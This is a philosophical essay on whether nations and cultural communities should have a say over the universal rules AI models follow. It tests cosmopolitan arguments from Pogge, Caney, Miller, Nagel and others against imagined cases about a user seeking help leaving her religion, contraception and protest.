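# Cosmopolitan objections to giving peoples a say over universal AI norms

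## Persons, peoples and the rules that AI models follow

A handful of companies make the AI models that people in almost every country now use, and a model follows largely the same rules wherever its user lives. Those rules determine what the model will explain, what it will refuse and whose instructions come first. Some argue that peoples (nations, cultural communities, Indigenous peoples) are therefore owed a say over these rules. Cosmopolitans object that only individual persons have ultimate moral standing, and that being born into one nation or culture is an accident that should not decide how an AI treats anyone. Most of the arguments on both sides come from an older dispute in political philosophy about the moral claims of nations.

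Suppose a young woman, Nadia, wants to leave the religion she grew up in and asks an AI assistant how to do it. Her country, which is imaginary, forbids this by law, as some real countries do. The *Anti-Conversion Laws Compendium* (2023), published by USCIRF, a US government commission on religious freedom, defines an apostasy law as one that applies to someone whom the state regards as a member of a religion and who seeks to leave it for another or for none. Such a law either makes leaving a crime or sends the case to a court hostile to apostates. The person's own beliefs may not matter, since some governments assign a religion by parentage.

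Counts of apostasy laws differ with the method. USCIRF found seven countries with a national apostasy law whose text its researchers could locate. In *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019*, Pew Research Center counted any restriction on conversion or penalty for leaving a religion, such as Algeria's bar on inheritance by converts from Islam, and found them in 22 of 198 countries and territories. Humanists International's *The Freedom of Thought Report 2025* (2026) lists nine countries where apostasy can carry the death penalty in all or part of the country. Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the freedom to change religion.

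The answer Nadia gets depends on who made the rule. Suppose one rule for all users requires models to give adults accurate information about changing religion, with a warning where the law makes converting dangerous. The assistant then tells Nadia what the law and the penalties are, what she should avoid putting in writing, and which groups abroad help people in her position. A woman in Lisbon who asks the same question gets the same answer without the warning.

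Suppose instead that Nadia's people sets the rule for assistants in its own country and has decided that assistants should not help anyone leave the faith. The assistant declines to help her, mentions the law, and suggests a religious scholar she could talk to about her doubts.

Or the answer may depend on a setting in Nadia's own account. If she has asked for a secular adviser, she gets much the same help as under the global rule. If at seventeen, when she still believed, she asked the assistant to answer all religious questions from within her faith, it will keep doing so until she changes the setting.

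A universal AI norm is a rule about how an AI model behaves that applies to all its users, wherever they are. Such a rule need not be permissive. "Never help a user to break the law of the country she is in" is universal, but a model following it could refuse Nadia and answer the woman in Lisbon.

### How a model gets its norms

A model acquires its norms in stages. In general training, it learns to predict a vast body of text and picks up attitudes from it that nobody wrote down as rules. The company influences this stage mostly by choosing the data. In post-training, the company gives the model its manner, values and refusals by training it on examples of good answers or rewarding the answers it prefers. The company may state its aims in a model specification, a written statement of how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority. After release, a developer who builds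 a product on the model adds system instructions, which users usually do not see. Finally, the user can adjust settings such as standing instructions or a memory of earlier conversations.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a specification of this kind, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its core as a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by their source. A fairly small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, sits at the top, and neither developers nor users can override them. Defaults rank below these rules and are the model's best guess at what is wanted when nobody has expressed a preference. A hint from the user is enough to change some defaults, such as tone, while others, such as objectivity, change only on an explicit instruction. The distinction between hard rules and defaults matters a good deal to Nadia, because if help with leaving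 a religion is only a default, the developer of a homework app in her country can switch it off.

OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final version. The public can comment, and OpenAI credits many revisions to outside feedback. A new version came out in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives the company's account of who does what. In that account, OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found that the hierarchy was fundamentally unchanged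 and that the Spec was still the only source of instructions at the highest level.

A specification describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match the text, partly because training lags behind revisions and partly because it sometimes produces behaviour that nobody intended. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, but each company wrote its own document.

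Nadia's people, as a people, controls none of these stages. Her state has more chance of influencing them because it makes law. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec puts more emphasis at its highest level on not violating applicable laws than the old one did. How much this matters in a case like hers depends on which laws count as applicable, and on whether explaining how people leave a religion counts as helping someone break the law against leaving. Localisation, which means adapting a model's behaviour to one country's language, law or customs, is another route to influence, and OpenAI has separate rules for it.

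### What a people is

A people is a group with a shared public culture or political life that claims the right to govern itself, whether or not it has a state. The Kurds are a people without a state of their own, living mainly in Turkey, Syria, Iraq and Iran. Canada is one state with several peoples, including the Québécois and the Cree.

A state is a set of institutions with legal authority over a territory, and a government is whoever runs those institutions at a given time. Governments often speak in the name of a people, and sometimes the people would agree. A culture is a body of language, custom and belief, which can spread well beyond any group that wants to rule itself. For example, hundreds of millions of people speak Spanish and share much literature and religion without forming one people. A population is everyone who lives in a place, including foreigners and members of other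 peoples.

The views of Nadia, her people and her government may all differ. Her government keeps the law against leaving in force, but it is hard to know whether her people supports that law, because open dissent is risky in her country. If she belongs to a minority that claims to govern itself, the people with a claim to speak on her behalf may not be the one whose government made the law. Whichever people she belongs to, a say for that people is supposed to be partly a say for her.

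### Three forms of a say

Talk of giving peoples "a say" covers powers that differ a great deal in whom they affect.

The most modest say a people could have is the power to adapt AI behaviour at home. Nadia's people would set the rule for its own country, and the woman in Lisbon would notice no change. "At home" could mean either everyone in the territory, including resident foreigners, or every member of the people, including emigrants. If Nadia moved to Lisbon, the rule would still apply to her only on the second reading.

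A people might instead share in deciding universal norms. Delegates from Nadia's people would meet with delegates from other peoples and settle one rule on religious questions for all users. If her people argued for refusal and lost, they would have had their say but would have to live with the permissive rule. Much would depend on the voting procedure, because giving each people one vote gives small peoples far more weight than allocating votes by population.

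A veto gives one people the power to block a universal norm for users everywhere. If Nadia's people vetoed the rule that models should help those who want to leave a religion, the woman in Lisbon would also lose its protection. The model would still have to respond when Nadia types her question, and unless the parties have agreed on a fallback, it will follow the company's own habits.

Someone can accept one of these powers and reject the others. For example, a people may want to run its own affairs without wanting to make rules for others, and a critic of local adaptation may be content for every people to be represented in a global assembly.

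### Who counts and who decides

Cosmopolitanism takes its name from the Greek for "citizen of the world", as Diogenes the Cynic called himself in the fourth century BCE when someone asked where he came from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), all cosmopolitan views share only a "nebulous core", the idea that all human beings are, or can and should be, citizens of a single community. Some versions focus on political institutions and others on moral norms.

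For the moral version the usual reference point is a definition by the philosopher Thomas Pogge. Uwe Steinhoff, a critic, calls it "almost canonized" and quotes it in full in *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'*. It has three features:

- *Individualism.* The ultimate units of moral concern are human beings. Families, tribes, religious and cultural communities, nations and states count only indirectly, through their members.
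- *Universality.* Every living human being has this status equally.
- *Generality.* Persons have this status for everyone, and not only for their compatriots or fellow believers.

Individualism means that if refusing Nadia is good for her religious community, that good has to consist in something good for the persons who make it up. Universality means that her interests weigh as much as those of the woman in Lisbon. Generality means that her interests are a proper concern for engineers in San Francisco who share neither her nationality nor her faith. Pogge's later chapter *Cosmopolitanism* adds an anonymity condition, which he takes from economics. It requires a cosmopolitan standard to give the same verdict if two people swap places and the pattern of treatment stays the same. An arrangement that leaves one woman informed and another uninformed is therefore no better or worse because Nadia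 is the uninformed one.

None of this requires people to care equally about everyone in daily life. Steinhoff objects that the definition, read literally, does require it, and notes that Pogge himself calls such a demand a "non-starter". Pogge's considered position is narrower: people may favour their friends and families, but when they help to design institutions that cross borders, they should set national loyalties aside and take impartial account of everyone affected. Writing rules for a model with users in nearly every country looks much more like designing such an institution than like choosing which friends to help.

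The three features concern who counts morally and leave open who should decide. A cosmopolitan may cite Article 18 to argue that refusing Nadia is wrong and still think that her people was the right body to make the rule, just as a citizen can think that parliament voted badly but had the right to vote. Another may agree that the refusal is wrong but think that the company, or Nadia herself, should have decided. People who hold any of these views can accept that Nadia matters as much as anyone else.

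Pogge leaves open whether equal concern for persons favours a world state, a system of sovereign states or something else. He writes that this is a partly empirical question about which arrangement would best serve persons' interests. Kjartan Koch Mikalsen, in *A Cosmopolitan Defense of State Sovereignty* (2012), likewise sees no necessary conflict between Pogge's three features and a legal order of equal sovereign states. He criticises many cosmopolitans for working out what justice requires but neglecting who may determine it in a particular case.

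Moral cosmopolitanism is the view that individual persons, all equally, are the ultimate units of moral concern for everyone. Institutional cosmopolitanism is the further view that political institutions should be global, with authority over or alongside states. Some positions fall in between. For example, Pogge's *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (1992) proposes dispersing sovereignty over nested territorial units.

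### The cosmopolitan objection

The case against giving peoples a say starts from moral cosmopolitanism and needs several further steps. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Only individual persons have ultimate moral standing, and all have it equally. A people matters only through its members.
2. Nobody chooses the nation or culture she is born into, and an accident of that kind should not decide how an AI model treats her.
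3. If peoples have a say over AI norms, the people a user was born into will help to decide how a model treats her, or how much her voice counts in the making of the rules.
4. Neither the value of cultural membership to persons nor a people's claim to collective self-determination (control over its own common affairs, free from rule by outsiders) is enough to justify this.
5. Some norms can apply to all users without imposing one culture's values on the rest.
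6. Therefore peoples are not owed a say over universal AI norms, and models should follow norms that treat persons everywhere as equals.

The second premise applies to AI a familiar idea from debates about global poverty. The political theorist Simon Caney, quoted in The Open University's *International distributive justice*, claims that "a person's nationality or citizenship should not determine their entitlements". Caney is discussing what people are entitled to under a theory of justice, so the premise also assumes that such a claim covers a model's answer to Nadia.

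The third premise has two halves because peoples can have a say in different ways. When peoples adapt models at home, a user's birth affects the answer she gets, as when a model refuses Nadia but not the woman in Lisbon. When peoples vote on one rule for all, both women get the same answer, but their influence over the rule depends on birth. If each people has one vote, a member of a people of 300,000 has, on average, a thousand times the share in the decision that a member of a people of 300 million has. Under a veto, a user's treatment can depend on a people she does not belong to.

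The argument's conclusion is about what peoples are owed, so a company could accept the whole argument and still consult them. It might do so because they know things about their languages and customs that its staff do not, or because a government requires consultation from companies doing business in its country.

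## The argument that nationality and culture are morally arbitrary

The claim that a person's country of birth should not decide what she gets grew out of a theory about a single society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that nobody deserves either her starting place in society or her inborn talents. He held that factors that are "arbitrary from a moral point of view" should not improperly influence how a society distributes its resources (quoted in Schemmel, 2007, *On the Usefulness of Luck Egalitarian Arguments for Global Justice*).

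Rawls built a thought experiment on this idea. People choose the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their own class and talents from them. Rawls thought they would agree on the difference principle, which permits inequalities of income and wealth only where they benefit the worst-off group, because any of them might turn out to be at the bottom. To keep the problem manageable, he imagined society as closed and self-sufficient, so the people behind the veil all belonged to one country and knew that they did.

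Liberals oppose inherited rank, and citizenship in a rich country works much like it. The textbook chapter *Moral cosmopolitanism* credits Joseph Carens with the comparison to feudal privilege. Charles Beitz had already argued in 1979, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), that trade and political interdependence had created a global scheme of cooperation, so borders no longer marked the limits of social obligation. He concluded that Rawls's veil of ignorance must hide people's citizenship too, and that the difference principle must apply to the worst-off people in the world. Pogge reached a similar conclusion in *Realizing Rawls* (1989), where he called nationality "just one further deep contingency", like genetic endowment, race, gender and class.

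Put as a list of premises, their argument runs:

1. Nobody chooses or earns the country she is born in.
2. Among people who live under shared institutions, features that nobody chose or earned should not give some people larger shares of income and opportunity, unless the worst-off gain from the arrangement.
3. People in different countries live under shared institutions, those of the world economy.
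4. Therefore birth in one country rather than another should not give some people larger shares, unless the worst-off people in the world gain.

The claim about shared institutions drew early criticism. Brian Barry pointed out that people traded pottery and ornaments in prehistoric times, and that nobody thinks of the Beaker Folk and their trading partners as one cooperative enterprise. Caney responds by dropping the claim. He imagines two societies, one rich and one very poor, that know of each other but have no contact. He then compares two people with the same abilities and needs, one from each society, and cannot see what entitles the person in the rich society to more.

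Caney's view that justice doesn't depend on shared institutions has an implication that many philosophers find hard to believe. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the world has become perfectly just when the lost city of Atlantis rises from the sea with a small stock of diamonds for each inhabitant. On Caney's view, this makes the world unjust, although nobody has done anything to anyone. Nadia and the woman in Lisbon at least use the same model, though that may or may not give them a shared institution in Beitz's sense.

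### From shares to authority

Rawls, Beitz and Pogge were writing about what people get. A model's answer fits this framework fairly easily, because information about medicine or law affects a person's opportunities, as money does. But the cosmopolitan objection concludes with a claim about who may make the rules. Someone can show that Nadia's income is unfairly low without settling who should set the taxes in her country. An argument about fair shares therefore needs an extra premise to support a conclusion about authority, and there are several candidates.

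A cosmopolitan could hold that nobody has the authority to bring about an unjust distribution. On this view, if birth should not decide which answers people get, no people is entitled to make a rule that lets birth decide. This is too strong, since a parliament that passes an unfair tax still has the authority to tax. The view also does not apply to many of the disputed cases, because a people that wants only a seat in a global assembly, or that would write the same rule as everyone else, does not make the distribution of answers unequal.

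Alternatively, authority could itself count as a good, in which case birth should not give anyone a larger share of it. This is a serious objection to giving a people of 300,000 the same vote as a people of 300 million, but not to an assembly that allocates votes by population. It also doesn't obviously count against local adaptation, where Nadia and the woman in Lisbon each have a vote on the rule for their own country.

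A stronger premise is that nobody may make rules for a person merely because of where she was born. This premise does count against local adaptation. But most people who live under Portuguese law do so because they were born in Portugal, so the premise would also undermine the authority of the Portuguese parliament, which few cosmopolitans want. It would likewise undermine the nested territorial units that Pogge himself proposes.

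The weaker requirement that remains is that if birth determines who makes the rules for a person, and she fares worse than others as a result, she is owed a justification she could reasonably accept. The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia, holds a similar principle, that people can reasonably reject a global order that turns arbitrary facts about them into differences in advantage. The weaker requirement is plausible, and ordinary government can often meet it. People who live side by side need common laws on property and traffic, and territory is a workable way of deciding who makes them.

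The arbitrariness argument can put the burden of proof on those who want peoples to have a say, but it cannot by itself defeat their position. They could meet that burden if cultural membership or collective self-determination turned out to be valuable enough to the persons concerned. The fact that nobody chooses her birthplace has no bearing on how valuable either is.

### Two birthplaces

Suppose Nadia and Joana, the woman in Lisbon, differ only in where they were born. Both are 24 and training as nurses, and neither is cleverer, richer or harder-working than the other. They ask the same model the same questions.

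Nadia and Joana each tell the model that they have had a fever for two days. Malaria is common where Nadia lives, so the model tells her to get a blood test today. It tells Joana to rest and drink plenty of water. The advice differs because of where they were born, but nobody has grounds for complaint, since identical answers would have served one of them badly.

Next, Joana and Nadia each ask about emergency contraception, which works only in the first few days after sex. Joana learns which pills exist, how soon to take them and where to buy them. The rule for Nadia's country requires assistants to refer unmarried women to a doctor, and the next available appointment is in a week.

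Nadia and Joana ask how to meet other women. Both get suggestions, but the model also warns Nadia that her country punishes same-sex relationships and that the police there read messages on dating apps. The warning is unpleasant to read, but the burden on her comes from the law, and the warning helps her live with it. It would be different if the model told Nadia that her attraction was an illness but didn't tell Joana the same.

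Finally, Joana and Nadia ask how to organise a march against a new law. Their answers differ because the rules on permits differ, and Nadia also gets advice on keeping the marchers' names off her phone. Suppose the company decides that planning a march is too dangerous for Nadia and has the model decline. The company is responding to a real difference in risk. But the same model would presumably tell Joana how to climb a mountain where people regularly die, after warning her of the danger, and it is hard to see why Nadia should have less freedom to take a risk for a cause.

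Asking whether one standard lies behind both answers does not separate the fever case from the contraception case. Both fever answers follow from "look first for the dangerous causes that are likely where the user lives", but "answer each user as her people has decided" is also one standard for everybody. The important difference in the contraception case is that Nadia is worse served than Joana in something she has reason to want, and somebody has to say how to compare how well the two are served.

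In *Against Global Egalitarianism*, the Oxford political philosopher David Miller (2005) doubts that anyone can judge whether people in different cultures have equal opportunities. He imagines two villages. If one has a football pitch and the other a tennis court, their members have equal opportunities, since both count as sporting facilities. If one has a school and the other a church, they do not, and it would be sophistry to say that both villages enjoy "access to enlightenment". Within a society, people rely on shared understandings to judge which substitutions are fair, but Miller thinks the world as a whole has no such understandings. If the model sends Joana to a therapist when she is in distress and sends Nadia to a religious counsellor, the same difficulty arises in judging whether it has served them equally well.

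Miller does allow comparison where one set of opportunities is strictly smaller than another, as he thinks a typical citizen of Niger's is compared with a French citizen's. In the contraception case, Nadia's set seems strictly smaller than Joana's, because Joana can also get a referral to a doctor. Someone who favours the rule could reply that it protects Nadia from advice that her people considers harmful. But it is hard to count this as a benefit to her when she asked for the advice and, in the example, wants the same things as Joana.

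Even here, Nadia's complaint may depend little on the comparison with Joana. If the company stopped answering Joana as well, the inequality would vanish and Nadia would still not get the pills in time. If the refusal wrongs her, it does so because she needed the information, and it would wrong her even if every woman got the same refusal. Miller makes a parallel point about poverty, that people can agree extreme deprivation is unjust without agreeing that inequality is the reason.

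For AI norms, this suggests a minimum level of help that every user can expect, though not the same help for everyone. The comparison with Joana matters more to Nadia's complaint when neither woman had a strong claim to the help. If the two paid the same price, and the company gave Joana patient tutoring for her nursing exams but gave Nadia a thin summary for no reason other than birthplace, Nadia could fairly object to the difference itself.

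### Miller on the word "arbitrary"

Miller's best-known objection, made in the 2005 article and again in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), is that the argument confuses two senses of "morally arbitrary". Calling a feature of a person morally arbitrary may mean that she is not responsible for having it, or that it should make no difference to how others treat her. He argues that cosmopolitans show that nationality is arbitrary in the first sense, and then write as if they had shown that it is arbitrary in the second.

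Cosmopolitans need a further principle to get from the claim that nationality is unchosen to the claim that it is morally irrelevant. Miller supplies a likely one, that treating people differently is wrong if they differ only in features for which they are not responsible. His counterexample is disability from birth, which nobody is responsible for but almost everyone thinks justifies extra resources. Since an unchosen feature can be highly relevant, cosmopolitans still have to explain why nationality resembles hair colour more than it resembles need.

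People don't choose their parents either, yet family ties are often thought to matter a great deal. Miller also uses a family example, but to challenge a slightly different step, the one from equal worth to equal treatment. When a child goes missing, it is equally bad whoever she is, and the police should search as hard for her as for any other child. But her father has an overwhelming reason to look for her that a stranger lacks.

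Pogge confines such loyalties to private life and asks for impartiality in the design of institutions. Steinhoff thinks impartiality is too much to ask even there. He describes a mother who can vote for one of three international health-care schemes. Two would save slightly more children than the third, but only the third would save hers. Steinhoff thinks it is morally permissible for her to vote for the third.

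These examples provide less support for giving peoples a say than they seem to. The father and the mother have reasons that come from their relationship to a particular child. An AI company has no closer relationship to Joana than to Nadia. It has users in almost every country, so it seems more like the police in Miller's example, who should search equally hard for every child. Special ties among compatriots are also reasons for them to do more for one another, which might explain why Nadia's people should pay for a better model in their own language. But the contraception rule gives Nadia less than a foreigner gets. To defend that, her compatriots need a claim to authority over her, not just a claim to care especially for her.

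Cosmopolitans have also tried to repair the argument directly. Knight (2011, *In Defence of Cosmopolitanism*) accepts that Miller's disability example refutes a ban on different *treatment* and proposes a ban on unequal *advantage* instead. The new principle requires treating a wheelchair user differently so that she does not end up worse off. It also gives the natural verdicts on Nadia's fever and the warning about dating apps. Knight argues that everyone is entitled to equal consideration, which rules out disadvantaging people for their race or sex. Such disadvantage is wrong, on this view, because people are not responsible for their race or sex. Knight concludes that nobody should be disadvantaged because of anything they are not responsible for, which usually includes their nationality.

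Knight admits that his claim about why race and sex are off limits is the most controversial part of his argument. Religion is a hard case for it. Suppose Nadia chose to leave her faith after careful thought, and the model gives her worse medical advice because of this. Her complaint is as strong as it would be if the model had done so because she is a woman, even though she is responsible for leaving her faith and not for her sex. Knight answers that a chosen belief may affect a person's share only through the conduct it leads to, such as working less. This gives the right result in Nadia's case, but it also suggests a simpler explanation, that faith and sex have no bearing on what medical advice a person needs.

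That explanation implies that nationality is irrelevant in the contraception case for the same reason, and it doesn't require anyone to prove anything about choice. But cosmopolitans must now argue for irrelevance topic by topic, since where Nadia lives is clearly relevant to her fever.

Knight's position is a form of luck egalitarianism, which holds that inequalities are just only if they reflect choices for which people are responsible. Rawls also calls some factors arbitrary, but Tan explains in *A Defense of Luck Egalitarianism* that Rawls and the luck egalitarians use the distinction between luck and choice for different purposes. Accepting what Rawls says about talents within one society therefore doesn't commit someone to Knight's conclusion about the world.

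Nils Holtug pressed Miller further in *The Cosmopolitan Strikes Back*, and the exchange narrowed the dispute. In *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, Miller concedes that disability need not be a problem for a luck egalitarian. He uses eye colour as his example instead, which is irrelevant to most jobs but relevant to playing a film character whom the script describes as blue-eyed. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the principles one already holds, so calling nationality arbitrary adds nothing to those principles. Miller grants that a luck egalitarian can consistently condemn national inequalities, but the argument then depends entirely on luck egalitarianism and will not persuade anyone who rejects it.

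Holtug seems to be right about this, and he also has a strong intuition on his side. He thinks it would be obscene to ask two children in danger for their nationality before deciding which to rescue. Miller replies that a Swede may pull a fellow Swede out of the water first because each expects the other to do the same. Even if Miller is right about people, his reply doesn't apply to an AI model, which has no compatriots.

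### Shared coercion in place of birth

Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel accept that birthplace is an accident but deny that such accidents are unjust in themselves. On their view, the objection to arbitrary inequality applies only among people who live under the same state. Blake argues that because a state restricts people's autonomy by forcing them to obey its laws, it must be able to justify those laws to each of them. The laws also determine who owns what, and he argues that the people at the bottom could accept such an order only if it ruled out arbitrary inequalities. Foreigners do not live under it, so on his view they have no claim to equal shares, though they do have a claim to help in securing a decent state of their own.

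In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), Nagel argues that citizens are both subject to their state's rules and the people in whose name it imposes them. This makes them partly responsible for the inequalities the rules allow, and gives them standing to ask why they should accept those inequalities. In a passage that Mises Review quotes, he similarly reads Rawls as holding that the principle against arbitrary inequalities applies only among people who share legal and political institutions. According to Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), Nagel therefore thinks that a state need not justify to foreigners why it has not weighed their interests equally, provided its policies respect their basic human rights.

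Nagel's account gives little support to either side when applied to AI. OpenAI cannot fine or imprison anyone, Nadia can close the app, and the company does not act in her name. On this account, she and Joana can ask the company to respect their human rights, but little more. Those rights may well cover information about leaving a religion, but they do not cover equal tutoring for a nursing exam.

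If Nadia's government orders the refusal by law, however, her state is using force to limit what she can learn, and it owes her a justification that it does not owe Joana. But Nadia's claim is against her state. Blake's and Nagel's accounts of what fellow citizens owe each other do not give a people a claim on a foreign company's product.

Critics find Nagel's view perverse. In a chapter of *Sovereign Justice* (2011), edited by Aurélio, De Angelis and Queiroz, Tan argues that it protects people who have some say in the rules but not those who have none, who are usually more vulnerable. Members of the Pomona College class also worried that the case for equality would be weaker in an authoritarian state than in a democracy, because people under authoritarian rule are less responsible for the rules. Nadia, whose government punishes open dissent, would then have a weaker claim to equal treatment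 at home than Joana has. Nagel can answer that a regime which expects its subjects to uphold its laws still rules in their name, but that relies on a very loose idea of authorship.

Other critics dispute the facts. Arash Abizadeh points out that states coerce foreigners at their borders. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that the World Trade Organization directly makes rules for the citizens of its member states, because leaving it is not a real option. A similar argument could apply to a model if schools, clinics and employers in Nadia's country all came to depend on it, since she would then lose a great deal by closing the app.

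If that happened, equal answers might still be the wrong remedy. *On the surprising implications of coercion theory* poses a dilemma for arguments like Blake's. If coercion is necessary for people's autonomy, that necessity fully justifies it. If it is not necessary, an equal distribution of goods cannot make up for it, though political equality might. By that reasoning, people under a model's unavoidable rules would have a claim to an equal voice in making them. But the claim would belong to each person, and it would take a further argument to show that it should be exercised through peoples.

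### Culture and citizenship

So far the argument has treated nationality and culture as a single accident. But citizenship is a legal status, and Portugal could give it to Nadia tomorrow without changing anything she believes or wants, whereas culture shapes both. Martha Nussbaum, quoted in Kime's *Nagel* (2008), writes that "any human being might have been born in any nation". Yet a Nadia who had grown up in Lisbon would speak another language and would probably have different hopes and fears. We can easily imagine two women who differ only in their passports, but women who differ in culture will differ in other ways too, so we can no longer hold everything else equal, as Caney's example does.

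Miller discusses an example from Darrel Moellendorf, who wants a child in rural Mozambique to have the same chance of reaching a senior post at a Swiss bank as a Swiss executive's child. The child from Mozambique is less likely to be fluent in German or French. Miller thinks that unless the whole world speaks one language, the most anyone can sensibly ask for is an equivalent chance, perhaps at a bank in Mozambique. What counts as equivalent then depends on what people in each place value.

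Culture is also less accidental for adults than for infants, because people keep parts of the culture they grew up in, revise others and sometimes leave it. Some communitarian philosophers go further and deny that an unchosen origin is a problem. Alasdair MacIntyre, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia, grants that birthplace and parentage are contingent facts but holds that, from the patriotic standpoint, they determine what a person ought to do. He concludes that this standpoint is incompatible with the impartial moral one, which most liberal nationalists would not accept.

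A user's culture can thus be relevant to what counts as a good answer, much as a disability is relevant to what counts as a fair share. A devout woman with diabetes who asks about fasting needs an answer that takes her reasons for fasting seriously. This would be true even if her culture did nothing else for her, such as supplying the options she chooses from. But the relevant culture is the one a user holds, and birthplace is only evidence of it, which in Nadia's case is poor. A model that inferred culture from location would serve users badly by sending Nadia to a religious scholar and giving secular advice to a devout emigrant from her country who now lives in Lisbon.

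### The location of the developer

Accidents of birth also affect who makes the rules now. A company can reply that it wrote its model specification because it built the model, which was an achievement and not an accident. This reply has some merit, but the chance to work at such a company depends heavily on where a person grew up and what passport she holds. That is Rawls's original point about starting places. On its own, this dependence shows only that the opportunity was unfair, since people can acquire a right to manage what they make even if others never had the chance to make it.

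The company's location matters more directly through the law. OpenAI is subject to American law, and Americans elect the people who write it. Neither Joana nor Nadia can vote in the United States. Suppose the United States banned advice on emergency contraception, and the company found it simplest to apply the ban everywhere. Nadia and Joana would get the same answer, so comparing their answers would reveal nothing wrong. Yet Joana would have lost something she needed because of a decision by voters in a country where she happens not to have been born.

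Uniform rules can therefore depend on accidents of birth as much as local ones do. A cosmopolitan who demands a justification from Nadia's people must also demand one from the company, and cannot use the arbitrariness argument to deny peoples a say while leaving the decision in California. The company may have good answers. Somebody has to write the rules, its staff know how the models work, and dissatisfied users can try a competitor. These answers would be equally good if the company moved to Jakarta. But if its rules on contraception or dissent would change with the move, its users have reason to ask why they should live by the version written in San Francisco.

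## Equal moral standing does not settle who should decide

Even if the company, their governments and the United Nations all agreed that Nadia and Joana matter equally, that would not settle who should write the rules for the model they use. A world assembly, their own countries and the company could each claim to treat them as equals. Cosmopolitan philosophers have long distinguished equal moral standing from the question of who should decide, but their vocabulary makes the distinction hard to follow.

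### Two uses of the word "institutional"

In his 1992 article on sovereignty, Pogge contrasts moral cosmopolitanism with legal cosmopolitanism, which calls for a world order that makes all persons fellow citizens with equivalent rights and duties. He divides moral cosmopolitanism into two versions. The interactional version places duties directly on persons and groups. The institutional version, which Pogge defends, sets standards for how social institutions treat persons, and makes the people who uphold an institution jointly responsible for its effects.

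Charles Beitz, unlike Pogge, uses "institutional cosmopolitanism" for the view that the world should have global political institutions, which is close to what Pogge calls legal cosmopolitanism. Dufek (2013), in *Why strong moral cosmopolitanism requires a world-state*, quotes Beitz's remark that there is "no necessary link between moral and institutional cosmopolitanism". Pogge is an institutional cosmopolitan in his own sense, but this does not commit him to being one in Beitz's. The dispute over who should write AI norms concerns institutional cosmopolitanism in Beitz's sense.

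Pogge's division still affects whom Nadia can hold responsible. Suppose her government buys a homework app for every school and asks the developer to switch off help with leaving a religion, which the model gives by default. On the interactional version, the officials and the developer each wrong her if she has a right to that help. On the institutional version, the question is whether the whole arrangement leaves people like her without secure access to the information when a feasible alternative would provide it. The arrangement includes the law, the school contract and the company's decision to let developers change this default. The company's staff in San Francisco could then share responsibility for what happens to her, even if they have never heard of the app.

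Neither version requires a world authority. Dufek also quotes Brian Barry, who thought one could consistently count everyone's interests equally and conclude that a system of states with only weak international authority would serve those interests best. In his later chapter, Pogge agrees that a real risk of despotism or civil war would be a good moral reason to oppose a world state. But he adds that this risk is no objection to equal concern for persons, because anyone with that concern will reject an institution that endangers people.

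### Peoples as a means of serving persons

A moral cosmopolitan can therefore favour giving peoples a say. Suppose a model follows a universal norm of urging anyone who reports violence at home to call the police, but in one country the police usually send the woman back to her husband. A national panel with the power to adapt the norm would know this and would have the model give the number of a women's shelter. The panel should have this power because it makes women safer. Barry, as quoted by Mikalsen, thought that the value of all political structures comes entirely from what they contribute to human rights and well-being.

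A say of this kind is conditional. If the panel told the model to send women home, the reason for giving the panel power would be gone. Beitz accepted the same condition for colonies. According to Mikalsen, Beitz held that a people under foreign rule has a right to govern itself only if there is reason to think independence will make its society less unjust. Applied to AI, this means a people has no complaint about a foreign company's rules as long as those rules serve its members better than the people's own rules would. Many will find this hard to accept, and those who think collective self-determination is valuable in itself reject it.

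Mikalsen also rejects it, but his argument rests on the rights of persons. Following Kant, he holds that each person has a right to be independent of other people's arbitrary choices. General principles of justice do not settle every case, and reasonable people apply them differently. If one of two neighbours decides where her freedom ends and the other's begins, the other is subject to her private judgement, even if she judges fairly. Mikalsen concludes that only a public authority can rightfully draw such lines, so the state is part of justice between persons and not merely a means to it.

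The point about general principles clearly applies to AI. "Respect freedom of religion" does not settle whether a model should offer a devout sixteen-year-old unrequested arguments against her faith. Somebody has to decide, and Mikalsen gives a reason why a public body should do so. His argument is weaker for peoples without a state, such as the Kurds, because it depends on courts, legislation and enforcement. It is also doubtful that a government that punishes dissent frees Nadia from other people's arbitrary choices.

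Pogge's 1992 proposal would spread authority more widely by dispersing sovereignty vertically. People would belong to several nested territorial units, and no single unit would have all the authority or loyalty that states now claim. He expected this to improve the prospects for peace and global democracy, and to reduce poverty, oppression and environmental damage. In his later chapter, he cites the United States and the European Union as evidence that dividing power between higher and lower levels is workable. He also allows societies to secure human rights in different ways. Some might rely mainly on the courts, and some non-liberal societies might use arrangements that suit their cultures better, provided that everyone has secure access to what the rights protect.

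### Ypi's case for states

In *Statist Cosmopolitanism*, the political theorist Lea Ypi (2008) separates questions of principle, about what people should do, from questions of agency, about how they can do it. She defends global equality as a principle and thinks that dividing humanity into states would be indefensible without it. On the question of agency, she argues that equality cannot be achieved without states.

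Ypi's reasons concern how political change happens and how it lasts. Citizens of a state have procedures for binding one another to new laws, which makes reform feasible. They also share a history and a civic education, which can lead them to support a reform after they adopt it. Ypi thinks designers of global institutions usually explain how to create them but seldom why anyone would stay loyal to them. She accepts that people are more willing to act for those they feel close to, but denies that this feeling is the source of their duties, so a duty to strangers can be universal even if people learn to carry it out in their own state.

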